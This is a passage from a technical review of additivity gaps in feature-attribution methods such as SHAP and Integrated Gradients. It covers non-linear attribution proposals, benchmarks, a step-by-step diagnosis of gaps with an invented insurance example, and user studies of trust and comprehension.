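One of the paper's alternatives gives each feature the average output with that feature held at its value. For the wet rush hour, if the other feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, rain gets (12 + 19)/2 = 15.5 minutes and rush hour gets 16. These are easy to interpret as average delivery times, but they total 31.5, so they can't be shares of a 19-minute prediction.

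Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, give up linearity as well. They point out that the impossibility proofs rely on linearity, because a linear method maps many different models to the same contributions. Their method chooses an intercept b and contributions φᵢ to minimise

Σ | v(S) − b − Σφᵢ |ᵖ

over all subsets S, where the inner sum covers the features in S. A larger p puts more weight on the worst misses. The full set of features gets no special treatment, so the contributions generally leave a gap. With p = 2 the method is still linear and gives the "best additive fit" in the three-feature table above, with its better R² and its gap of 0.5.

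They tested how well the proposal ranks features. For boosted trees trained on 12 datasets, they revealed the features in order of contribution and measured how quickly the output rose. Versions of the new method came first on eight datasets. A Shapley-type method, chosen for each dataset from ten variants, came first on two others. The egalitarian least core, which is non-linear but keeps the exact sum, came first on the remaining two. Some margins were tiny, and the best value of p varied.

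These results give more support to dropping linearity than to dropping the exact sum. Rankings can't show whether an exact sum does harm, because adding an equal share of the gap to every contribution restores the total without changing the order. Li and colleagues describe the exact-sum requirement as redundant when only the ranking matters. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly notes that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do, even though they generally don't sum to the output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of the properties the paper considers desirable, which include faithfulness and stability.

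An exact sum is therefore worth requiring when the task is to divide up an amount, such as a premium. It adds little when people need only a ranking, and it doesn't help them predict the effect of a change.

### Tests with known contributions

For most models nobody knows the true contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, got around this by building models as sums of separate terms, so that they could read the contribution of each term directly. They generated 2,000 formulas and also trained GAMs and neural networks with this structure on real data. The error in this selection of their results is the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles:

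| Data and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS criminal records, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS criminal records, network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit data, network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP was the most accurate of the five explainers in every case. It was also the most accurate on the generated formulas, but every explainer became less accurate as the formulas included more features, more interactions, and more features per interaction.

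SHAP's scores need careful reading, because the test can't detect a wrong split between interacting features. When a model has a term for two features together, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explainer's contributions for both and compare the total with the model's. For the delivery model, they would compare 4 + 5 with 9 and find no error. They would also find no error if an explainer gave all 9 minutes to the rain. SHAP's near-zero errors show that it assigns the right amount to each group of interacting features, but not how well it divides that amount within the group.

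They also checked whether explainers whose totals came closer to the model's output had more faithful contributions. The rank correlation between closeness and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 for the GAM on credit data to 1 for the network on criminal records, so a close total did not reliably indicate faithful contributions.

Later benchmarks are designed to separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model. If a formula generates the data and a network learns it imperfectly, an accurate explanation of the network will differ from the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs its synthetic data with handcrafted models whose workings are known. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each of its eight test cases twice, explaining first the true formula and then models fitted to noisy data from it. Errors in the first run can come only from the explainer, while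 errors in the second can also include interactions that are in the fitted model but not in the formula.

Results also depend on how a benchmark defines a feature's true contribution when features interact. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests SHAP and LIME against a gradient-based method, defines it for non-linear data as the feature's slope times its value, rescaled. For the wet rush hour, that gives 6 and 7, or 46% and 54% of the total. The exact Shapley values are 44% and 56%, so this benchmark would penalize SHAP even if it computed them without error.

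## Tracing a large gap to its cause

When an explanation doesn't add up, a single row rarely shows why. A gap of 0.3 could come from the wrong baseline value, too few samples or a layer that the software doesn't recognise. These causes leave different patterns, so it helps to compute the signed gap on a few hundred rows before testing anything. The tests then work best in this order:

1. The wrong output, scale, row order or model version
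2. A numerical fault
3. Too little computation
4. A model component that the method can't handle
5. A substitute model that fits poorly

The order matters because an early mistake can produce the same symptom as a later one. If someone compares a sum in log-odds with a probability, adding integration steps brings the gap closer to a fixed nonzero value, as it would with an unsupported component. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar sequence for two methods that disagree about a prediction. They check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, then measure each method's error against a run with more computation. They call the disagreement real only after these checks.

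| Pattern across rows | First suspect | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The same gap on every row | Baseline value | Use the explainer's own baseline value |
| Gaps that vanish when the totals are converted | Scale | Recompute in the explainer's units |
| Large gaps of both signs that average zero | Row order | Sort both lists and compare them |
| Tiny gaps on most rows, enormous ones on a few | Overflow or malformed input | Rerun those rows with higher precision or repaired values |
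| Gaps that shrink with more computation | Computing budget | Double or quadruple the budget |
| Gaps only on rows that share some property | Unsupported component | Bypass the component |
| Scattered gaps that more computation doesn't reduce | Substitute model | Compare the sum with the substitute's output |

### Output, baseline and rows

Plotting the rebuilt output, φ₀ + Σφᵢ, against the model's output reveals most measurement errors. If the explanation is exact, the points lie on the diagonal. A wrong baseline value shifts every point off the diagonal by the same amount. If the software halves every prediction after the stage being explained, the points form a straight line with the wrong slope. Mixing log-odds with probabilities bends the line into an S, and a cap on the predictions gives the plot a flat edge.

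An offset that is constant in log-odds varies from row to row in probability, so anyone who looks only at probabilities could mistake it for a fault that affects some rows more than others.

A constant offset can appear when the software has cut down the background dataset. Before version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, SHAP did this without logging a message. If the average output is 0.30 over the full data and 0.27 over the rows that SHAP kept, a user who takes 0.30 as the baseline value will find a gap of −0.03 on every row. Using the explainer's own baseline value, 0.27, removes the gap.

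One way to check for a suspected mix-up of rows is to sort the rebuilt outputs and the model's outputs separately. If the two sorted lists match, the numbers are right and only the pairing is wrong. Explaining one row by itself is another good test for most models. It doesn't work for DataRobot's time-series models, where two rows with otherwise identical values get different contributions at different points in the sequence.

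If the logged predictions came from a different model version than the explainer used, the points usually scatter around the diagonal, since a retrained model tends to make similar but not identical predictions. Running the explainer's version on the same row can test for this. If its output matches the rebuilt total but not the logged prediction, the logged prediction came from another version.

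### Numerical faults

A few enormous gaps among many tiny ones suggest that a number has overflowed or that the explainer received bad input. For example, a company might record missing incomes as −999 and replace that code before passing the data to the model. If the explainer gets the raw table instead, only the rows with missing incomes will have large gaps, and replacing the code in one of those rows should close its gap.

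Missing values can cause a gap even in an otherwise clean table if the explainer sends them down a different branch than the model does. SHAP 0.52.0 fixed this mismatch in its GPU tree explainer. Comparing the gaps on rows with and without missing values would reveal such a fault.

Some isolated gaps come from rounding at a split in a decision tree. *Float precision at split boundaries* gives an example in the documentation for tidypredict, a tool that translates models into R or database code. The model in the example has one rule for values above 6.2259998 and another for values at or below it. The training data contained 6.226, which the model rounded to 6.2259998 when it stored the number in 32 bits. The original model therefore applies the "at or below" rule to 6.226, but software that keeps 64 bits applies the "above" rule.

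An explainer that reads the tree at the wrong precision would make the same mistake. Its gap would equal the difference between the two branches, however small the rounding error. An analyst can confirm this by listing the affected rows, checking whether each has a value almost exactly on a split, and converting those values to 32 bits before running the explainer again.

Instability in deep trees affects whole models. Mohammadi and colleagues tested tree explainers on four text classifiers whose trees were up to 100 levels deep. The largest gaps reached about 10⁹ for SHAP, 10³⁰ for shapiq and at least 10¹⁸⁶ for Linear TreeShap. This breakdown didn't occur on a fifth classifier, whose trees were limited to 20 levels.

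Some numerical gaps are harder to recognize. On simpler synthetic data, Linear TreeShap's worst gap grew from 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for forests with 10 leaves to about 10 for forests with 10,000 leaves. For some forest sizes in between, the gaps must have looked like ordinary approximation error. Wettenstein and colleagues retrained with deeper trees to find where the standard algorithm fails. Retraining with shallower trees could show whether a gap goes away, but it changes the model as well as the arithmetic. A cleaner test is to explain the same trees with a stable algorithm that uses the same value function, because if the gap then disappears, the arithmetic caused it.

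### Does more computation help?

The next test is to increase the number of samples or integration steps and see how fast the gap shrinks. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, give the two usual rates. Random sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The error of a simple integration rule falls in proportion to the number of steps. Starting from a gap of 0.40, the patterns look like this:

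| Source of the gap | Original budget | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Integration, simple rule | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| The method or a substitute model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half integration, half method | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The sampling row describes the typical gap over many data rows or repeated runs, because chance can make any single gap grow. The test also needs a method that allows a gap. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to add up to the required total, so its gap would be zero in every column.

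The mixed case in the last row is easy to misread because the gap shrinks at first. With a simple integration rule, two runs are enough to estimate its limit. If r(m) is the gap with m steps, the limit is roughly 2r(2m) − r(m). A limit near zero means more steps will close the gap.

The number of steps needed varies. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on language models. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but varied more for Qwen, for which the paper used 1,000. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a study of text classification, the error improved little beyond about 300 steps. The gap can level off above zero, so its size at the plateau matters too.

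Software can limit this test. Google Cloud advises users to start at 50 steps and increase the number until the sum is accurate enough, but its service accepts at most 100. Its integration rule is more efficient than the simple one, so 100 steps may be as accurate as several hundred elsewhere. If 100 steps aren't enough, the user has to compute the explanation with other software.

Some methods have two sources of numerical error, and reducing only one can make the gap stop shrinking before it has reached its minimum. *Causal Integrated Gradients* has one error from using a limited number of integration steps and another from estimating the direction of its path with small finite differences. Adding steps reduces only the first error, while reducing the second requires smaller differences.

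With enough steps, the individual contributions should stop changing, as should their sum. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather-forecasting networks, therefore compares the contributions from m steps with those from 2m. On the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the change in output, and the contributions were similar to those from eight. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, four steps accounted for 98.8% of the change in predicted rainfall and 64 steps for 99.99%. The contribution maps looked much the same, except that rainfall contributions were slightly weaker at four steps. The tool uses four steps by default for speed, but its developers recommend eight for users with their own graphics processor, because the gap at four sometimes exceeds 5%.

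### Gaps that computation doesn't reduce

If the gap levels off well above zero, the method may not be designed to match the expected total. For example, path-sampled integrated gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines between the original baseline x′ and the input. Kamalov and colleagues prove that the gap, measured from x′, equals the model's average output at those baselines minus its output at x′.

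For the curve f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ between 0 and 1, with baselines spread evenly, the contribution is 0.192, but the output rises by 0.993. The gap is 0.801, or 81% of the rise, regardless of the number of steps. Setting φ₀ to the average output along the path closes the gap. Because this average differs from row to row, the error doesn't appear as a constant offset.

A component that the explainer doesn't support produces a more uneven gap, close to zero for rows where the component has no effect and large for rows where it does. For example, if a network has a custom operation that affects predictions only for customers with several accounts, sorting the rows by gap would bring those customers to the top. Replacing the operation with a supported one, or bypassing it, should remove their gaps.

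If the rows don't show which component is at fault, one can run a binary search through the network's layers. Each check involves combining a middle layer's outputs into one number with random weights, explaining that number, and testing whether the attributions add up to the right total. If they do, the fault is probably in a later layer; if not, it is earlier. Sixteen layers take about four checks. Updating the software before writing a new rule may make the rule unnecessary. For instance, SHAP's neural-network explainer gained support for the SELU activation function in 2024.

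When an explanation relies on a substitute model, its total can be compared with the outputs of both the substitute and the real model. If the total matches only the substitute's output, the substitute is a poor fit to the real model.

Wettenstein and colleagues describe a common practice of training a tree ensemble to imitate a complex model and then explaining the trees with TreeSHAP. This substitution is easy to overlook because SHAP's additivity check passes even when the trees imitate the original model badly.

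### An invented case

In an invented example, an insurer's neural network sets a customer's premium at £500. The baseline is a standard driver with no claims, for whom the network predicts £400. The explanation uses Integrated Gradients with ten steps and takes the slope at the end of each. Its contributions total £80, which leaves £20 of the £100 difference unexplained, a relative gap of 20%.

An analyst works through the tests:

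| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the saved model on the customer and the baseline | £500 and £400, both as recorded |
| Look for conversions, exposures and caps | None; the model works in pounds throughout |
| Repeat the explanation in double precision | The total changes by less than £0.001 |
| Use 20 steps | The gap falls to £17.50 |
| Use 40 steps | £16.25 |
| Use 80 steps | £15.63 |

The first three results rule out a measurement error and make a numerical fault unlikely. The next three show that integration error accounts for only about £5 of the missing £20. Each doubling of the number of steps removes half as much of the gap as the one before, so the gap approaches 2 × 17.50 − 20 = £15 as the number of steps grows.

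The analyst then explains the premiums of 1,000 customers, using 80 steps for each. The gap is below £1 for 930 of them and between £14.50 and £16.50 for the other 70. Those 70 are exactly the customers who have made at least three claims. The model's code ends with a rule that adds £15 for three or more claims. This surcharge jumps at the third claim and is flat on either side, so its slope is zero wherever the software measures it.

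To confirm this, the analyst switches the rule off. The customer's premium drops to £485, the contributions don't change, and the gap falls from £15.63 to £0.63. There is no substitute model, so the fifth cause doesn't apply.

The repair is simple because the surcharge depends on only one feature. The analyst raises the contribution for claims by £15, from £8 to £23, and uses 320 steps to reduce the remaining gap to 16 pence. Scaling up all the original contributions to total £100 would also have closed the gap, but it would have assigned only £10 to claims and spread the other £13 over features that don't affect the surcharge.

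### What a large gap shows

The £20 gap showed that the first explanation of the premium was faulty, but not that the £500 price was wrong, since the insurer intended the surcharge and the model applied it correctly. A different fault could have left the same £20 missing, so the analyst needed the pattern across customers to identify claims as the cause.

Some contributions in a failed explanation may still be right, but a reader can't tell which until someone finds the cause of the gap. An explanation with a gap can also still rank the inputs well. *GNN-VIEW* offers gradient-times-input as a fast alternative to Integrated Gradients, although its contributions generally don't add up. The method still performed well in tests that removed the highest-ranked inputs first and measured how much the forecast changed.

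### Recompute, change method or withhold

Recomputing is enough when the gap came from a measurement error, a numerical fault or too small a budget, provided the new run closes the gap and the contributions stay stable when the budget doubles. If the gap stops shrinking as the budget grows but is still too large, the options are to repair the component, as in the insurance case, or to change the method. A method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs works with any component, but its contributions may measure something different, so the new explanation has to include its value function and baseline.

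Changing the baseline needs more caution, because it changes what the prediction is compared with. Google Cloud suggests starting with median values, then trying random ones, then a pair of baselines at the minimum and maximum. But if someone keeps whichever baseline gives the smallest gap, the size of the gap determines which question the explanation answers. It is better to choose the baseline first and use the extra computation to reduce the gap for that baseline.

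If the cause is still unknown and the gap is larger than the smallest contribution a reader might act on, the explanation should be withheld. A known but unrepaired fault can justify a more lenient rule when its effect is small. For example, DataRobot's former 1% limit dealt with a rare problem between SHAP and XGBoost.

Once the insurer knew the cause, it may have needed to withhold only some explanations. It could have released the other 930 while it repaired the 70. Releasing them before the analyst found the rule would have been riskier, because a small gap can also come from errors that cancel out.

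An insurer that withholds the contributions can still rerun the model with two claims instead of three and tell the customer the new premium, say £482.

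## How people respond to incomplete explanations

An explanation that leaves part of a prediction unaccounted for can affect people's trust, reliance and comprehension, which experiments measure separately. Trust is a person's stated attitude, usually recorded as a questionnaire rating. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as changing an answer to match it. Comprehension is whether the person can answer questions about the explanation correctly. One can change without the others. For example, a customer could understand every line of the insurer's breakdown, distrust it because £20 is missing, and still pay the £500.

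The experiments described here varied how faithfully an explanation represented the model, which features it mentioned, how much uncertainty it displayed or which chart it used. None varied the additivity gap, so any conclusion about gaps is an inference from a related kind of incompleteness.

### Early work on fidelity and trust

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished between the soundness and completeness of an explanation. An explanation is sound if its statements about the system are true, and complete if it covers everything the system does. A lack of either can cause an additivity gap. In the delivery example, adding one feature at a time omits the 4 minutes that the features add jointly, whereas a numerical fault makes the contributions wrong.

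Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations of a music recommender. Completeness improved people's understanding of how the recommender worked more than soundness did. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. The study was small and largely qualitative, so it is better evidence that the two qualities have different effects than of how large those effects are.

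*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a larger online experiment that tested fidelity and model accuracy together. Of the 327 people recruited, 286 provided valid data. Participants played social media administrators looking for offensive tweets. Each judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again with a classifier's labels shown alongside.

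The three classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. Each came with one of three explanations: the four words that most influenced the label, four words picked at random, or no highlighted words. The influential words were enough on their own to reproduce almost every label, while the random words reproduced about three quarters. The participants' average trust, over 19 questionnaire items, was:

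| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected people's trust more than the explanation did. The explanation's fidelity made a clear difference only for the classifier with middling accuracy, where showing random words as the explanation lowered trust by 0.4, or about 0.8 standard deviations. People's sense of understanding that classifier also fell, from 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. None of the explanations raised trust above its level when people saw no explanation.

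Papenmeier and colleagues also measured reliance by counting how often people gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so. For the 97% classifier, the rate was 36% with influential words, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. The group with no explanation reported the most trust in the classifier but was the least likely to switch to its wrong answers. These rates are uncertain because such an accurate classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their measure of behaviour as ambiguous and highly variable.

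A large, visible additivity gap would plausibly also lower trust in a middling model, but this experiment only weakly supports this, because four random words make no sense as an explanation, while contributions that cover 80% of a prediction may look entirely sensible.

### High fidelity and misplaced trust

An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give people the wrong idea of the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students' top choices were race and gender to leave out, and previous time in jail and missed court dates to include.

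They then built a model that did the opposite by using race and gender and ignoring the two preferred facts. It predicted outcomes with 83% accuracy. They also built three explanations of the model, each a short set of if-then rules that imitated its predictions. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

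| Rules shown | Race and gender | Preferred facts | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading explanations work because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value. If a model uses one and its explanation uses the other, the explanation matches the model's output on every input but names the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani use such a case to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead.

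Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 10% and 88% is very large. The students' written reasons suggest that they judged the model mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The question measured a stated intention, which is closer to trust than to reliance.

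Because all the explanations had nearly the same fidelity, the experiment can't show how people react when fidelity falls. It does suggest that a small gap could reassure people without good reason. A reader who sees that an explanation accounts for 98% of a score still needs to know whether it credits the features the model uses.

Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the group is too small to establish that interaction solves the problem.

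### Do readers notice what is missing?

Readers can respond sensibly to an incomplete explanation only if they realise that something is missing. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models estimated a person's risk of chronic disease and were simple enough for every explanation to be fully faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

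Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed with two features
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction
- the model's own structure

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model used body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised the predicted risk, so the correct response to a statement about direction was "cannot infer".

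People did fairly well on questions about what the explanations contained, answering 85% correctly for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the smallest change and 50% for the model's structure. They did much worse on questions about what was missing, where the best result was 39%, for the smallest change. The published regression implies about 20% for the bar chart, below the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

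For the bar chart and the model's structure, people who wrongly inferred missing information were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing. When the explanations did contain the information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. Participants also rated the bar chart and the map as the easiest to understand, although they over-interpreted these explanations most often.

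Xuan and colleagues used overall importance scores, not contributions to one prediction, and measured comprehension instead of trust or reliance. Their results still make it doubtful that readers would notice an unlabelled remainder. Unlike the missing information in this study, a remainder can be found by subtraction if the reader has the baseline value, the contributions and the prediction, and knows that the numbers should add up.

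### Charts designed to show additivity

Waterfall and force plots are designed to show how the contributions add up to the prediction, whereas a bar chart starts every contribution from zero. A waterfall plot starts at the baseline value and begins each bar where the previous one ended, so the last bar ends at the prediction. A force plot puts all the contributions on one line, with the positive and negative ones on opposite sides, meeting at the prediction.

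Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three SHAP charts in two experiments with a total of 546 participants. The 267 participants in the first experiment were recruited online and had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw SHAP explanations of a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. Each person used two of the charts, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions per chart.

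The questions covered which features mattered most, which ones pushed the price up or down, and how contributions combined. The published regression implies these rates of correct answers for a typical participant, averaged over the order in which people saw the charts:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features (2 questions) | 87% | 88% | 77% |
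| Positive and negative effects (4 questions) | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity (3 questions) | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Overall, people did no better with waterfall plots than with bar charts. Force plots roughly halved the odds of a correct answer about the most important features. Participants also rated force plots as less informative, and these lower ratings seem to explain about a quarter of the force plots' effect on total scores. Bar charts and waterfall plots got similar ratings.

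#### The additivity questions

The additivity questions are the most relevant to gaps because they tested the property that waterfall plots emphasise. In the three questions, participants had to find the combined effect of two features on the price, the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount, and a combination of features, chosen from four, that would do the same.

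The waterfall plot's lead of about 7 percentage points on these questions is not reliable, because it comes from two regression coefficients that are each smaller than their standard error. The plot didn't help people who were new to the task. When people saw it second, it did slightly better than the bar chart, both on the additivity questions and on those about positive and negative effects. They had already practised on another chart by then, so a waterfall plot may help people once they understand the task.

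People scored especially low on the question about the smallest set, partly because many seem to have overlooked the word "minimal". If any sufficient set had counted, 52% would have been correct. Leaving this question out of the analysis didn't change the main results.

Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the more complex chart may cancel out the benefit of the extra information. The tasks may also be part of the reason, since finding the combined effect of two features means adding two numbers that a bar chart already shows.

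#### The second experiment

The force plot may have performed poorly because of its design rather than the idea behind it. The standard version puts positive contributions on the left, while the other two charts put them on the right. The standard waterfall plot is also unusual because people have to read it from bottom to top.

In the second experiment, 279 new participants used versions with both oddities reversed. The new designs brought no notable improvement. The force plot no longer looked much worse than the others, but its improvement over the first experiment was not statistically significant. The clearest evidence against force plots therefore comes from the first experiment, but the force plot was the only one with a horizontal layout, which may account for some of the difference.

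Experience and ability made little difference in either experiment. People who were used to charts or knew more about AI benefited no more than others from the complex designs. In the combined data, people who knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

#### What the charts did not test

Neither experiment included an explanation with an additivity gap, and participants were not asked whether the contributions accounted for the price. The results show how well people combine contributions, not how they react when part of the output is left unexplained. They do make it unlikely that most readers would find a gap unaided, since graduates who were asked to combine contributions with a chart in front of them got only about half of these questions right.

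Participants also drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased, 91% expected the price to rise or fall. The right answer was "you cannot tell", because Shapley values don't determine how the prediction would change, for the reasons given by Bilodeau and colleagues. Some participants may have relied on common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices, rather than on the chart.

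### An explanation that adds up to far too much

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that leaves large gaps, although the study was not designed to study gaps. It used both methods to explain predictions from QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 removes one feature at a time from the input, as in the delivery example, where the contributions added up to 13 minutes instead of 9.

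In one of their fictional cases, a 65-year-old woman has an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. The Occlusion-1 explanation lists these effects, in percentage points, relative to a healthy 40-year-old woman:

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index | −2.2 |
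| Total | +108.4 |

The effects add up to more than three times the risk they are supposed to explain. Even if the healthy woman's risk were zero, the gap would be −76.5 percentage points. The list is complete, since these six are the only features on which the two women differ. The sum is too large because the features reinforce one another in the model. Without difficulty swallowing, the risk would drop to 1.1%, so that symptom is credited with nearly all of the risk, and so is age.

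The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP explanations as charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as text. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 0 to 10. The public trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP, by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.70), and so did the students, by 0.38 points (0.02 to 0.75). Both groups also believed they understood Occlusion-1 better, by 0.45 points among the public and 0.58 among the students.

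The format may account for much of this preference. In both groups, people felt they understood the text version better than the SHAP chart, but there was no clear evidence of a similar difference with the Occlusion-1 chart. The public trusted the text version more than SHAP, while the students trusted the chart version more. Rago and colleagues had no text version of SHAP, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the format.

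Actual comprehension was poor. When people had to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four options, about 24% to 39% succeeded, depending on the group and the method, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The two methods did not differ reliably. One wrong option described the percentage as the feature's portion of the predicted risk. Anyone who chose it for Occlusion-1 would have mistaken the effects for shares of a total.

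Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing explanations with and without a gap, and participants trusted the method with the gap slightly more. The result shows that people do not necessarily distrust an explanation with a very large gap, even when they can see the prediction. It does not show that they prefer gaps, because the methods also differed in wording and sometimes in format. Their trust was not necessarily misplaced either. Each Occlusion-1 figure is the correct change in predicted risk if that one feature took its healthy value, and the accompanying text explained this, so the figures would mislead only a reader who added them up.

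### Displaying uncertainty

Printing a measure of uncertainty beside each contribution might help if readers don't notice a remainder. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied a related kind of uncertainty, which comes from imprecise inputs. Participants played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject wines. An AI system predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, two of which were uncertain.

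Wang and colleagues tested five ways of presenting a wine's predicted score. One showed only the score. Two also showed each measurement's contribution, either with its uncertainty, such as −2.1 ± 1.0, or without it. The last two, also with and without displayed uncertainty, reduced the contributions of the uncertain measurements and moved part of them to the other measurements, which Wang and colleagues call suppression. Each person used two versions for 15 wines each, and the analysis included 131 people.

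Displaying uncertainty without suppression didn't reliably change trust, confidence or the number of correct decisions, but it slowed people down from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine. Suppression had clearer effects. Average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree", and correct decisions rose from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15. When the suppressed version also displayed the remaining uncertainty, average trust was 1.87, still higher than with ordinary contributions.

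The experiment can't show whether the additional trust was deserved in general, because the AI system's score was always on the correct side of the threshold for accepting a wine. Anyone who followed the system more closely therefore made better decisions. If the system had sometimes been wrong, the same people might have made more mistakes.

The average also combines people who responded differently. When the display included uncertainty, the scores from people who were comfortable with uncertainty differed from the system's by 2.11 points on average, compared with 3.58 points for the others. Wang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it relies on a few general personality questions.

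Interviews with 12 university students and graduates suggest why displayed uncertainty had no consistent effect. Some became surer of a decision after seeing the possible range, while others focused on the worst case and lowered their estimate. One participant thought low vinegar taint should have improved a wine, but the explanation gave it a slightly negative contribution of −0.1. Because the uncertainty was ±1.0, she treated the contribution as positive, in line with what she already believed, and raised her estimate by a full point.

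Another interviewee noticed that the separate uncertainties didn't add up to the uncertainty of the total. The numbers were correct, because the squares of independent uncertainties add, so ±3 and ±4 combine to ±5, not ±7. This is a single remark, but it shows that some readers check sums and may think correct numbers are wrong if nobody explains how to combine them.

The ± figure gives a range for what a contribution might be, whereas an additivity gap is a known amount that the explanation hasn't assigned to any feature. Still, the two are similar enough to suggest that readers would also have mixed reactions to a gap printed without an interpretation. It is unknown whether readers would take as long to process it.

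### Disclosing limitations

Another option is to warn people about a model before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants evaluated an AI system that checked photographs for melanoma, a type of skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the prediction.

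The groups differed in their introduction to the system. One saw no examples, while others saw examples in which the AI was confident, unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a patient's skin could greatly change the prediction. This group scored 3.99 on questions checking whether participants had noticed the warning, compared with 3.40 for the others.

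The researchers measured calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, by comparing people's ratings with the AI's accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Disclosing the limitation was the only part of the introduction that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only for ratings of individual cases, not for general trust in the system. Calibration did not steadily improve as people worked through the 15 cases.

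The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants also had trouble distinguishing how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The trust ratings in the other experiments therefore call for caution, since a person asked about trust in an explanation may partly be rating the prediction.

The study gives only indirect support for disclosing an additivity gap, because the disclosed limitation was a weakness of the model and an additivity gap is a weakness of the explanation. If the pattern also holds for additivity gaps, a note beside the affected prediction would help more than a general statement that explanations can be incomplete, but Ventura and colleagues did not test this inference.

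### When lower trust is the right response

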